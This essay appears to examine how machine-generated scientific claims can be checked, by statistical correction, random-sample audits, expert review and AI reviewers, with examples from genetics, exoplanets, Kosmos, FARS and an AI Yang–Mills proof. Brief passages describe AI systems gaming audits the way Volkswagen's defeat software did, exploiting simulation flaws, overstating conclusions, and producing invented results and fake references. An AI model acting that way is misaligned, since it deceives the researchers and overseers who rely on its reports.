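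Neither procedure removes BCY1, the probable error. Its P value is below 0.0001, so it would survive Bonferroni correction even among 500 tests. Adam's mistake there came from its model of the cell, which correcting for chance can't fix.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also depends on how the tests are related. It holds if they are independent, or if their errors tend to go in the same direction. Three of Adam's hypotheses concern one enzyme and three concern another, so their errors may be linked in some other way. In 2001 Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published a stricter version that allows any kind of link. It divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 3.6 for 20 tests and only 9.8 for 10,000. This version would keep 15 of Adam's hypotheses, including BNA3 but not YER152C.

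### Genes for depression

These corrections work only if people know how many tests were run, and for years researchers looking for the genetic causes of depression didn't. They would pick a gene with a plausible role, such as one that affects the brain chemical serotonin, and compare how common its variants were in patients and in healthy people. The review *Major Depressive Disorder* counts more than 1,500 such studies of over 200 genes, with conflicting results.

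Most of the samples were far too small. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists pooled results for 26 of the genes. For a variant of the serotonin receptor gene HTR2A, seven studies together had 768 patients and 959 healthy people, which gave them about a 6% chance of detecting an effect of the size they estimated. An 80% chance would have required a sample of 55,781.

Seven of the 26 genes had P values below 5%, when chance would produce one or two. But several genes had more than one test. The serotonin transporter gene, for example, has seven entries in the table, three of them below 5%. Nobody can count the tests that researchers ran but never published, so nobody can work out the proper correction.

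In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019), Border and colleagues tested 18 candidate genes for depression, each already the subject of at least ten studies, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a later candidate-gene study that found no significant associations of its own, summarises their result as little evidence that any of the variants affects the risk of depression.

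Genome-wide studies test variants across the whole genome instead of preselected candidates. They usually accept a variant only if P is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, the Bonferroni limit for a million independent tests. As a made-up example, suppose that 1,000 of a million variants affect depression and that a study has a 10% chance of detecting each of them. With a limit of 5%, it would accept about 100 true variants and 50,000 false ones. With the genome-wide limit and a sample large enough to keep the 10% chance, it would still accept about 100 true variants, but probably no false ones.

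A study with the stricter genome-wide limit needs only about five times as many people as one with a 5% limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a given effect. Today's samples are huge mainly because the effects are so small. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* explains that the risk of depression is spread across a great many variants, so even before testing, any one common variant is unlikely to have a large effect.

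*Genome-wide association study of depression phenotypes in UK Biobank* uses the newer approach. Its team tested 322,580 people and found 17 regions of the genome that passed the genome-wide limit. When they checked these regions in an independent sample, the effects went in the same direction as in the first. If all 17 agreed, the probability of that happening by luck is about 1 in 131,000.

A second sample is a strong check because it tests only a few claims, chosen in advance. This advantage disappears if researchers change the claim. *What constitutes replication of a genotype–phenotype association* presents the conclusions of a working group that two US research institutes convened because geneticists disagreed about what counts as replication. One of its examples is DTNBP1, a gene linked to schizophrenia. Follow-up studies had often tested different markers in the gene, so a positive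 result in one study didn't confirm the result of the previous one, and each new marker added another chance of a false positive.

### Planets accepted by calculation

A P value isn't the probability that a claim is false, because it doesn't account for the base rate or rival explanations. Astronomers who search for planets around other stars calculate that probability directly.

NASA's Kepler telescope watched about 200,000 stars for small, regular dips in brightness, which occur when a planet passes in front of its star. The share of light that the planet blocks is roughly

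$$\text{depth}\approx\left(\frac{R_{\text{planet}}}{R_{\text{star}}}\right)^2$$

or about 1% for Jupiter and the Sun. A small companion star can cause the same dip. So can a distant pair of stars whose light mixes with that of the target. Astronomers used to rule these out by measuring how much the star wobbles, which gives the companion's mass. Kepler found thousands of candidates, mostly small and around faint stars, and there was never enough telescope time to check them all this way.

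Morton, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *False positive probabilities for all Kepler Objects of Interest*, applied a program called vespa to 7,056 candidates. For each one it compares a planet with several arrangements of stars that could cause the dip, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(H_i)=\frac{\pi_i L_i}{\sum_j \pi_j L_j}$$

Here π measures how common an arrangement is, and *L* measures how well the dip's depth, length and shape match simulated examples of it. The false-positive probability is the total probability of all the explanations other than a planet. Each candidate took about half an hour on one processor core, so 200 cores could finish them all in roughly a day.

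The team accepted candidates with a false-positive probability below 1%. This added 1,284 planets in one batch and more than doubled the number of confirmed Kepler planets. If the probabilities were right, fewer than 13 of the 1,284 should be false.

They were right only if the dip was real, it came from the target star, and the program's list of explanations was complete. Morton and colleagues therefore required each candidate to pass other tests first. They also compared vespa's results with wobble measurements of large candidates. The median false-positive probability was 0.004% for 43 confirmed planets and 97% for 43 pairs of stars. But at least two of three brown dwarfs (objects between planets and stars in mass) came out below 1%, because a brown dwarf is about as large as a giant planet and vespa doesn't estimate mass.

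### Planets that turned out to be stars

The same weakness soon caused errors. Shporer, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Three statistically validated K2 transiting warm Jupiter exoplanets confirmed as low-mass stars*, measured the masses of three objects that another team had accepted as planets using data from Kepler's second mission, K2. All three were small stars, with 9% to 16% of the Sun's mass. The other team had calculated the probability of a false positive as about 1 in 1,000 for two of them and 1 in 10,000 for the third.

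For two of the systems, the earlier team had underestimated the main star's size by about 20%, so the companion seemed small enough to be a planet. The program had fitted the star badly because some brightness measurements were poor and their stated uncertainties were too small. The earlier team had also looked for a second dip, which occurs when a glowing companion passes behind the main star. They assumed it would last as long as the first, but on these stretched orbits it lasted about 1.7 times as long or only two-thirds as long. Shporer and colleagues allowed for this and found a second dip in one of the systems.

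*275 Candidates and 149 Validated Planets Orbiting Bright Stars* (2018) reports that, by early 2018, follow-up work had shown six accepted planets to be false. The team's tests would have caught some of them. For example, two of the false planets produced deeper dips in brightness when astronomers measured light from a wider patch of sky, which suggested that a neighbouring star was responsible.

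More errors emerged when the European space telescope Gaia measured the distances to Kepler's stars and showed that some were much farther away than astronomers had thought. A more distant star must be larger to look as bright, and its companion must be larger too. *Revisiting Kepler Transiting Systems* (Niraula, Shporer and colleagues, 2022) concluded that three accepted planets are really stars, and that a fourth probably is. One of them, Kepler-854 b, came from the 2016 batch. The estimated radius of its main star rose from 1.25 to 2.56 times the Sun's, which doubled the companion's estimated radius to three times Jupiter's, too large for a planet.

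A few errors are well within the allowance of 13 for the 2016 batch. But Niraula and colleagues looked only at the four most suspicious cases, those with the largest revised sizes, so their count is a minimum. The fourth case also shows that a stated uncertainty can be very misleading. The earlier estimate of the star's radius was too small by a factor of four, even though its stated uncertainty was about 5%.

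In *ExoMiner* (2021), Valizadegan and colleagues trained a neural network for the same job. They scored about 30,600 Kepler signals with known labels, each with a version of the network that had not been trained on any signal from the same star. Of the 1,727 signals that scored above 0.99, five were false, an error rate of 0.3%. Of the 2,409 signals accepted using vespa's probability alone, at its own 1% limit, 446 were false, or 19%. (The error rate of the 2016 batch should be much lower, because Morton and colleagues applied other tests as well.) Valizadegan and colleagues then used their network to accept 301 new planets. At an error rate of 0.3%, about one of them would be false.

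Some of the labels were wrong, though. Kepler-854 b and Kepler-840 b were labelled as planets, and ExoMiner rejected both. The team had to count these as mistakes, although it noted that another catalogue listed both as false positives. Niraula and colleagues later showed that ExoMiner had been right. It would be more worrying if the network had learned to accept the kind of star that earlier methods mistook for a planet, because those mistakes would count as successes in the test.

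ExoMiner's successor sorts signals from TESS, a newer NASA telescope. *ExoMiner++* (2025) reports that the network sorted 147,568 signals and kept 7,330, which belong to about 2,000 objects. The team presents these as candidates for follow-up, so here the network is used only to choose where astronomers should look next.

### Checking a random sample

People can estimate the error rate of a large batch without a theory of how the errors arise. They draw some claims at random and check those thoroughly. If a share *e* of the batch is false, the chance that *n* random claims contain no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

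$$(1-e)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad e\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The table assumes that each check takes an expert ten hours.

| Random claims checked, all correct | Error rate could still be | Errors possible in 10,000 claims | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 30,000 |

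Three hundred checks that find no errors put the same 1% limit on the error rate whether there are 10,000 claims or 10 million, but for 10 million claims that limit allows up to 100,000 errors. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes ten times as many checks.

It takes much less work to show that a batch is bad. For GNoME, ten randomly chosen crystals all had known structures, which was enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 74% of the list did too.

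### The audit of Kosmos

Edison Scientific released Kosmos, an AI system, in 2025. A user gives it a data set and a goal, and it analyses the data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. It then writes reports in which every statement cites either its code or a paper. On average, it runs 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of Kosmos on 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They asked expert scientists to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or look for support in the literature. The experts couldn't see the code or papers Kosmos cited, so they were less likely to repeat its mistakes.

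The counts in the table are the ones that fit the published percentages. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the statements were a random sample.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

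The 58% for interpretations matters more than the overall 79% to a reader who wants to know what the data mean. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and confuse statistical significance with scientific value. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could be between about a third and three-quarters. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take roughly 375 interpretations.

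The team chose the three reports rather than sampling them at random, and statements from the same report may share errors, so the true uncertainty is wider than the table shows. When an expert was unsure because a statement was badly worded, the team clarified it and asked again. That is reasonable for measuring whether Kosmos's statements were correct, but ordinary readers don't get a clarification.

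Each discovery that Kosmos describes rests on about 25 claims. If 79% of claims are right, about five of the 25 will be wrong.

One of the showcased discoveries also illustrates the problem of multiple tests. While studying a DNA variant that seems to protect against type 2 diabetes, Kosmos searched several databases for links between five nearby genes and 12 proteins that control genes. It found one significant link, to a protein called ATF3, with P = 0.042. If that P value is uncorrected, the evidence is very weak, because 12 independent tests would produce at least one P value below 0.05 by chance 46% of the time. A Bonferroni correction would require P below 0.004. Other data support a role for SSR1, one of the five genes, but don't show that ATF3 is involved. Kosmos keeps its code, so a reader can count the tests it ran, which nobody can do for the old studies of depression.

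### Choosing what to test

A random sample is the best way to measure an error rate, but a laboratory usually tests claims to find true ones. In that case, it makes sense to test the most promising claims first and save a few tests for the rest.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the antibiotic halicin as an example of what AI has contributed to science. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues, mostly at MIT, trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules whose effect on the bacterium *E. coli* they had measured, then used it to rank a library of existing drugs and drug candidates. Of 99 top-ranked molecules they tested, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. One was halicin, which other researchers had studied as a treatment for diabetes.

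The team also tested 63 of the lowest-ranked molecules, and two worked. The success rate was 52% at the top of the list and 3% at the bottom, which is strong evidence that the ranking was informative. At the 3% rate, the network would miss roughly 30 working molecules among every 1,000 with scores that low.

Testing a few low-ranked molecules only modestly reduces the number of successes. At these rates, a laboratory that uses all 100 of its tests on top-ranked molecules finds about 52 that work. If it uses ten of those tests on molecules from the bottom of the list instead, it finds about 47, but it gets some warning if the network starts to reject good molecules.

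The choice is harder when many laboratories and AI systems compete for the same equipment. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to fall almost to zero while the cost of physical tests stays high. They cite an estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has doubled about every nine years. As treatments target ever smaller groups of patients, suitable trial volunteers will also become harder to find. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose markets in which AI agents and human researchers trade and negotiate for scarce resources such as laboratory time.

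Suppose a test costs $10,000 and a confirmed claim earns its producer $50,000. The test is worth paying for only if the claim has more than a 20% chance of being right. An agent that pays from its own budget has a reason to estimate that chance honestly, because an overconfident agent will lose money and eventually be unable to pay for more tests. Experts would then not have to rank every proposal.

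If an agent spends someone else's money, though, overconfidence will win it more tests. Even when bidders are honest, the highest bid will often come from whoever has overestimated a claim the most. A market also undervalues widely useful results that no one can profit from, such as evidence that a popular idea is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that markets can fail in this way, and they want people to design them so that such research still gets funding. They also accept that some benefits can't be reduced to a price.

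They think simulations can reduce the number of physical tests but not replace them, because AI agents can exploit flaws in a simulation. So a market can help decide which claims to test first, but it can't establish which are true.

### Errors that statistics can miss

Every P value depends on a null model, a description of what the data would look like if the claim were false. Small mistakes in that model matter most when the limit on P is strict. If random variation is 20% larger than the model assumes, about 10% of false claims will pass a limit of 5%, twice as many as intended. With the genome-wide limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸, between five and six in a million will pass, over 100 times as many as intended.

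Differences in ancestry can cause this problem in genetics. If the patients and healthy volunteers come from slightly different populations, thousands of harmless variants will differ between the groups. Geneticists look for this by plotting all the P values in a study, and one plot is enough for a million tests. Most variants should have no noticeable effect, so if even the ordinary ones look too significant, the null model is probably wrong. The method wouldn't have worked for Adam, because it had only 20 hypotheses and strong results for most of them.

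A low average error rate can also hide a few disastrous errors. Suppose ten of 10,000 claims about drug safety are wrong in ways that could kill patients. A random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one of them. The sensible approach is to identify the claims that could do serious harm and check all of them, which is practical only if they are a small share of the total.

Producers can also improve an error rate without making their important claims more reliable. If 40 of a system's 100 interesting claims are false, adding 900 trivial truths lowers the error rate from 40% to 4%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the same weakness. Suppose the lowest P value among 20 claims is 0.04. That claim fails at the 5% level because its limit is 0.0025. Adding 75 well-known facts with P values near zero raises the limit to 0.04, and the claim passes. Auditors should therefore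 group the claims before they see the results, and report a separate error rate for each group.

A producer that knows what an audit will cover can prepare for it. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. An AI system could develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it. If developers train it to do well on audits that mostly check calculations, it may make fewer errors in calculations but just as many in interpretations. The safest order is for the producer to publish all its claims first and for someone else to then draw the sample.

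## Review by human experts

An audit can establish that 95% of a system's claims are true, but those claims may still be old, trivial or overstated. Expert reviewers therefore judge whether a claim is new and important, whether the comparison behind it is fair, and whether the evidence supports it as worded. For example, Lean accepted OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that the version without a force is more interesting and probably much harder, which only someone who knows the subject could judge.

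### The Automated Mathematician

Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, or AM, as a doctoral student at Stanford in the mid-1970s. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and 243 rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and deciding which were interesting. Lenat reported that AM had arrived at prime numbers, the unique factorisation of whole numbers into primes, and Goldbach's conjecture. In 1977 the main international AI conference gave Lenat its award for young researchers.

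Nobody disputed AM's mathematics, which was centuries old. The bold claim was about the program, in which a few hundred general rules and a very simple procedure seemed to be enough for mathematical discovery. Lenat wrote that AM repeatedly took the top task from a list and tried to carry it out, and that this was "the whole control structure."

In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) compared this summary with the details in Lenat's thesis. They found that Lenat had not always coded the rules separately, although the summary implied he had. Some were mixed with the machinery that ran them, and some depended on what the program had already tried. The printed versions of the rules used vague terms such as "structurally similar", so a reader couldn't tell how AM recognised similarity, which might have been the hard part. Another rule raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned,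 so Lenat's own interests could have guided the search. Much of the discovery might therefore have depended on procedures that Lenat never explained.

Lenat accepted much of this. He admitted to some sloppiness, and said that AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big, if one counted each block of code once. But he maintained that the control procedure was as simple as he had reported, and that the complexity was inside the rules. He also said that the way AM wrote and tested tiny Lisp programs, which the critics had called obscure, was a fundamental source of its power.

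Lenat and John Seely Brown developed that point in a published reply the same year. AM represented each concept as a short program. Here, in modern notation, is one that tests whether two lists are equal:

```
(defun same (x y)
  (if (or (atom x) (atom y))
      (eq x y)
      (and (same (car x) (car y))
           (same (cdr x) (cdr y)))))
```

The fourth line compares the first items of the two lists, and the fifth compares everything after them. If AM deletes the comparison of first items, the program only tests whether the lists have the same length. A mathematician can read that test as equality between numbers. Lenat and Brown conceded that any system that generates enough short Lisp programs will produce some that an observer can interpret as sophisticated mathematics. They thought this was interesting in itself, and suggested looking for other languages in which small changes so often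 give something useful.

That defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim. AM's results are good evidence that Lisp is a rich place to search for elementary mathematics, and much weaker evidence that AM's rules could make discoveries elsewhere. A proof checker would have found nothing wrong with AM's output. The criticism required two people to read a long thesis closely, and it appeared eight years after the thesis.

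### A fair comparison

Many claims about machines depend on what the machine is compared with. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a learning program could arrange the large blocks of a computer chip in under six hours and at least as well as human engineers. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that simulated annealing, a much older search technique, often did better. Google's team replied that Cheng and Kahng's team had skipped the training on earlier chips that the method relies on and used far less computing power.

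Both sides had measurements but disagreed about which ones counted. To judge the dispute, a reviewer has to know how engineers design chips in practice and how much difference the missing training makes. Kahng, a leading expert, wrote a favourable commentary when the original paper appeared but retracted it in 2023 because of new information about the methods.

### The AI Scientist at a workshop

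Sakana AI's best-known discovery system is the AI Scientist, which generates an idea in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025 the company's staff chose three of the system's papers from a larger batch and submitted them unedited to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that three of the 43 submissions might be written by AI, but not which ones.

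Reviewers gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and rejected the other two. Sakana then withdrew the successful paper, as it had promised before the review began.

Workshops like this one accept roughly two papers in three. At that rate, three ordinary papers would get at most one acceptance about 26% of the time, so the result is consistent with the AI papers being typical submissions or somewhat worse. The workshop also invited negative results, and the accepted paper reported that a plausible technique had not helped, so it didn't need an important discovery to be accepted. Sakana's own staff judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard, and they found citation errors, including one that credited a famous type of neural network from 1997 to a 2016 textbook.

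The acceptance shows that a program can write a paper that three reviewers consider good enough for a workshop, after being warned that it might be machine-made. It is hard to infer more because Sakana chose which papers to submit, and nobody outside the company knows how the others would have done.

### Two committees, the same papers

A good score means more if other reviewers would have given it too. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the programme of the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The results for 166 papers were as follows.

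| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **First committee accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **First committee rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. They would have disagreed on about 64 if each had accepted as many papers at random. Still, the second committee rejected half the papers that the first accepted. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, and each again rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

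These figures give a rough estimate of the reviewers' accuracy if we assume that a fifth of the 2014 papers deserved acceptance and that the two committees made their errors independently. The table then fits committees that accept 77% of the deserving papers and 14% of the others, so 59% of the papers they accept deserve it. If the same committees reviewed papers from a machine and only 1% of those deserved acceptance, that share would fall to about 5%.

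Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because experts can differ about what is important. Cortes and Lawrence later found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers had no relation to how often other researchers cited them. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

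Reviewers also miss plain mistakes. Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* reported in 1998 that they had put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found an average of two each. At that rate, three reviewers would together find about 58% of the weaknesses if all were equally easy to miss. In practice some mistakes are harder to see than others, so all three reviewers will tend to miss the same ones.

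Experts sometimes make mistakes in their own results. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague asked other physicists for unpublished results to use as an AI test. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that each problem would take a leading physicist about a day. According to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra eventually solved 49 of the 50 problems, at a computing cost of less than $3 each, and pointed out subtle errors in several of the physicists' own answers.

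### More papers for the same reviewers

NeurIPS received about 1,700 papers in 2014, 9,100 in 2021 and 21,575 in 2025. If each of the 2025 papers got four reviews, and each review took six hours, the reviewing took about 260 years of full-time work, almost all of it unpaid.

The number of published papers was growing long before AI could write them. *How AI could slow scientific progress* says that it doubles every 12 years, or grows about 6% a year. Huxiu reports that new papers in high-energy physics theory on the preprint site arXiv rose much faster, by about 30% in the first ten months of 2026. AI is an obvious possible cause, but a rise in one field can have others.

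AI has also made writing quality, one of the quickest ways to judge a paper, less reliable. Mathijs De Vaan and colleagues compared preprints that scientists wrote with and without the help of language models. When scientists wrote unaided, journals were more likely to later accept papers with polished, complex prose. When they used language models, the relationship reversed, as AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports. An editor who used to reject a badly written paper after two pages now has to read further into a well-written one to find that it is weak.

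Journals and conferences have tried to limit submissions and recruit more reviewers. In October 2025 arXiv stopped taking computer science surveys and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Several machine-learning conferences now require authors to review other people's papers. This is sensible because the number of reviewers grows with the number of authors, but it assumes that each person can write only a limited number of papers. At three reviews per paper, OpenAI would have had to write 2,166 reviews for its 722 manuscripts.

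In mathematics, no such rule applies to results that companies announce online. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objects to a Caltech event in October 2026 at which participants used $2 million of AI credits to attack open problems. It complains that mathematicians have to verify, explain and sometimes discredit such results without pay or recognition. A formal proof reduces this work, but someone still has to explain the result. Quanta Magazine describes a proof by Levent Alpöge whose write-up was so poor that he apologised for it. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago redid the computations and wrote a clearer account for others.

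Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, argued in July 2026 that AI is making publishing slower and more expensive. In *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), Thorp says that careful human checking of AI-generated papers has become a bottleneck. *Science* uses software to help, and Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*, mentions a project to check whether its authors share their data and code. In *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, Thorp says that such tools improve the papers but "are not saving money", because the journal has to license them and people must analyse the reports and deal with every problem they turn up.

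Zhao Bin of Fudan University replied to Thorp's editorial with ten objections in Huxiu's *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026). Zhao thinks Thorp treats AI's early problems as permanent and blames AI for harm caused by the publish-or-perish system. Zhao proposes that software do the rough screening and people judge originality and ethics. Zhao also notes that Thorp has an interest in defending established journals, and that the editorial gives no figures for rejections, false alarms or fraudulent papers that got through.

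Zhao's complaint about figures is fair, although the reply gives none of its own on the cost of review, and Thorp at least knows the journal's budget. Zhao also objects that software can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a text, and points out that OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023. But this objection doesn't apply to most of the checks Thorp describes, which look for false references, copied text and altered images. Those problems matter whoever produced them. Zhao is probably right about incentives, but changing how universities promote people will take years, and the extra papers are already arriving.

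### Five physicists and one proof

The most intensive review of a machine's claim in 2026 concerned Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Proving that is half of a Millennium Prize problem. (The other half, the "mass gap", says that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.)

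In late October OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the existence half of the Yang–Mills prize problem. The written proof ran to 1,147 pages, and there was also a version in Lean. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that the company appointed outside teams of "shepherds" for this result and two others, to understand and verify each proof, explain it, check what it drew from earlier work and decide how to release it. The Yang–Mills team was Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross, who chaired it, shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for work on this theory, and Jaffe had co-written the official description of the prize problem.

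Lean had already checked the logic, so the committee concentrated on the meaning. In their 3 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were comparing the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the written one.

Douglas and colleagues said in their statement of 25 November that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem can be too weak if it shows only that some theory satisfies the general axioms for a quantum field theory, because those axioms also hold for theories in which particles never interact. The official problem therefore also asks for the right behaviour at very short distances. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and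 OpenAI's construction passed them.

The committee accepted the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, the version with gluons and no other particles. OpenAI's announcement also covered the theory of quarks and a grand unified theory, but the committee had not yet assessed the rest. Huxiu's article on AI in physics reports that physicists see the accepted result as confirming something they had always assumed. This does not diminish the proof, since mathematicians had tried to find one for decades.

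Douglas and colleagues said that the proof did not properly acknowledge the earlier work on which its construction is based. This affects how much of the achievement belongs to the machine, though not whether the theorem is true. Readers who want to learn the method also need to know where it came from. OpenAI had chosen these reviewers, so their public criticism is some evidence of their independence.

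The committee held back the proof during its review, and many mathematicians objected. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an advisory group of mathematicians, which argued that everyone should have the same access and that there was no scientific reason to wait once the Lean version was complete. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee put part of the proof online on 10 November.

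If OpenAI had published at once, people would have read the weak theorem as a proof of the full claim, but hundreds of outside readers might have noticed the weakness sooner than five did. By 25 November the committee still favoured a short, fixed delay, but thought physicists as a whole should decide the policy. In the meantime it released everything it had, marked "unassessed" and with a list of known problems. This arrangement seems best if people read the label.

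Other groups then sent the committee their own work on Yang–Mills theory. After reviewing a single submission, the committee said it could not promise to review each of the new ones.

### Who found the enzymes first?

Novelty can be even harder to judge than correctness, because it depends on what other people know. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. In early October, nobody yet knew what the new system does.

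Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

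Both sides' claims could all be true. The Copenhagen team could have found the system first, and it could still have been new to the published literature when Anthropic announced it. Two groups that search the same public databases for relatives of CRISPR may well find the same thing, with or without human guidance. Guidance from biologists wouldn't make the enzymes any less real, but it would make the episode weaker evidence of what the agents can do alone.

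Reviewers usually search the literature, but that can't settle this case because the rival work was unpublished. A reviewer would need dated records from Copenhagen, the full instructions and logs from Anthropic, and enough knowledge of these enzymes to decide whether work described as "essentially the same" is really different. The standard of novelty also has to be explicit. A-Lab's team eventually explained that by "new" it had meant new to its prediction platform. When Co-Scientist matched José Penadés's unpublished answer about superbugs, people took the match as a sign of the system's ability, but a similar match here counts against Anthropic's claim to be first.

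### Expert hours per claim

None of these reviewers published their hours, so the figures below are guesses about how long such work takes. The last column assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

| Kind of review | Assumption | Hours per claim | Years for 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a physics problem again | One expert for a day | 8 | 40 |
| Conference review | Four reviews of six hours | 24 | 120 |
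| Settling a dispute over novelty | Two specialists for a week | 80 | 400 |
| The Yang–Mills committee | Five experts at half time for four weeks | 400 | 2,000 |

Reviewers can easily divide some of this work, with one checking the references, another rerunning the code and a third looking for earlier results. Much of it doesn't need a senior scientist. Comparing the main claim with all the evidence is harder to share, because each reviewer may find nothing wrong with one part while nobody notices that the parts together don't support the claim. Adding reviewers also has limits, since even twelve referees could not fully verify the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

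Experts can often judge whether a comparison is fair once for a whole batch of claims. If a system uses the same test for 500 claims that its designs beat the best existing ones, an expert who finds the test unfair has dealt with all 500. Experts can also check a sample of claims for novelty, as Cheetham and Seshadri did when they looked up ten of GNoME's crystals.

Checks on novelty can often wait as well. An engineer who uses a correct formula loses nothing if somebody has already published it, so a thorough search is necessary only when someone wants a patent, a prize or a publication. But correctness needs to be checked by the time people start to rely on the claim.

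Reserving full review for the most important claims saves the most time. Suppose an expert spends one hour on each of 10,000 claims and picks 100 for a review as thorough as the Yang–Mills committee's. This takes 50,000 hours, or 25 years of work, compared with 2,000 years to review every claim that thoroughly. The quick first look is the weakest step, since the NeurIPS committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. A second expert who independently picked 100 claims might therefore choose 50 of the same ones and 50 different ones. The second expert's first look and the 50 extra reviews would bring the total to 40 years, and some of those 50 would be important claims that the first expert had passed over.

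## Review by other machines

Experts who choose 100 claims out of 10,000 for full review still have to glance at all 10,000, and AI systems could take over some or all of that reading. The need is already visible in AI research. In early 2026 the company Analemma ran FARS, an AI system that thinks up a research project, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Fifty-five volunteers then spent just over three weeks reviewing the papers, longer than FARS had taken to write them, and left 26 unread.

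A model can score each paper as a conference reviewer does, look for specific errors, or rerun the analysis to see whether it gets the same results. Two models can also argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, usually a person. It is far easier to buy more computing than to train more experts, so any of these methods could keep up with machine-made claims. But a machine reviewer is useful only if it catches errors that the system making the claim missed.

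### What a score from a machine means

Tang and colleagues had the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that marks papers out of 10, score 165 of the FARS papers. The average was 5.00. The 140 papers that people read received an average human score of 3.23, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. The people were stricter even though they had been told not to penalise a paper for being short.

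Zhang Zheng of the University of Hong Kong, writing on Huxiu, gives a more favorable comparison. The first 100 FARS papers averaged 5.05 from the automated reviewer, while human submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference averaged 4.21 and accepted ones 5.39. If the conference figures came from ICLR's own reviewers, these averages don't show that FARS writes better papers than the average human applicant, because the automated reviewer marks more leniently than people do. On human scores, FARS is about a point below the average submission.

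The automated score is better evidence for ranking one AI system against another. The same reviewer gave 110 papers from six earlier systems an average of 2.74, so if its scores are equally inflated for every system, FARS papers are better. The score can't show that the experiments took place as described. The human reviewers had the code, logs and raw data, and they flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (28%). These included invented results, methods missing from the code, and references to papers that don't exist.

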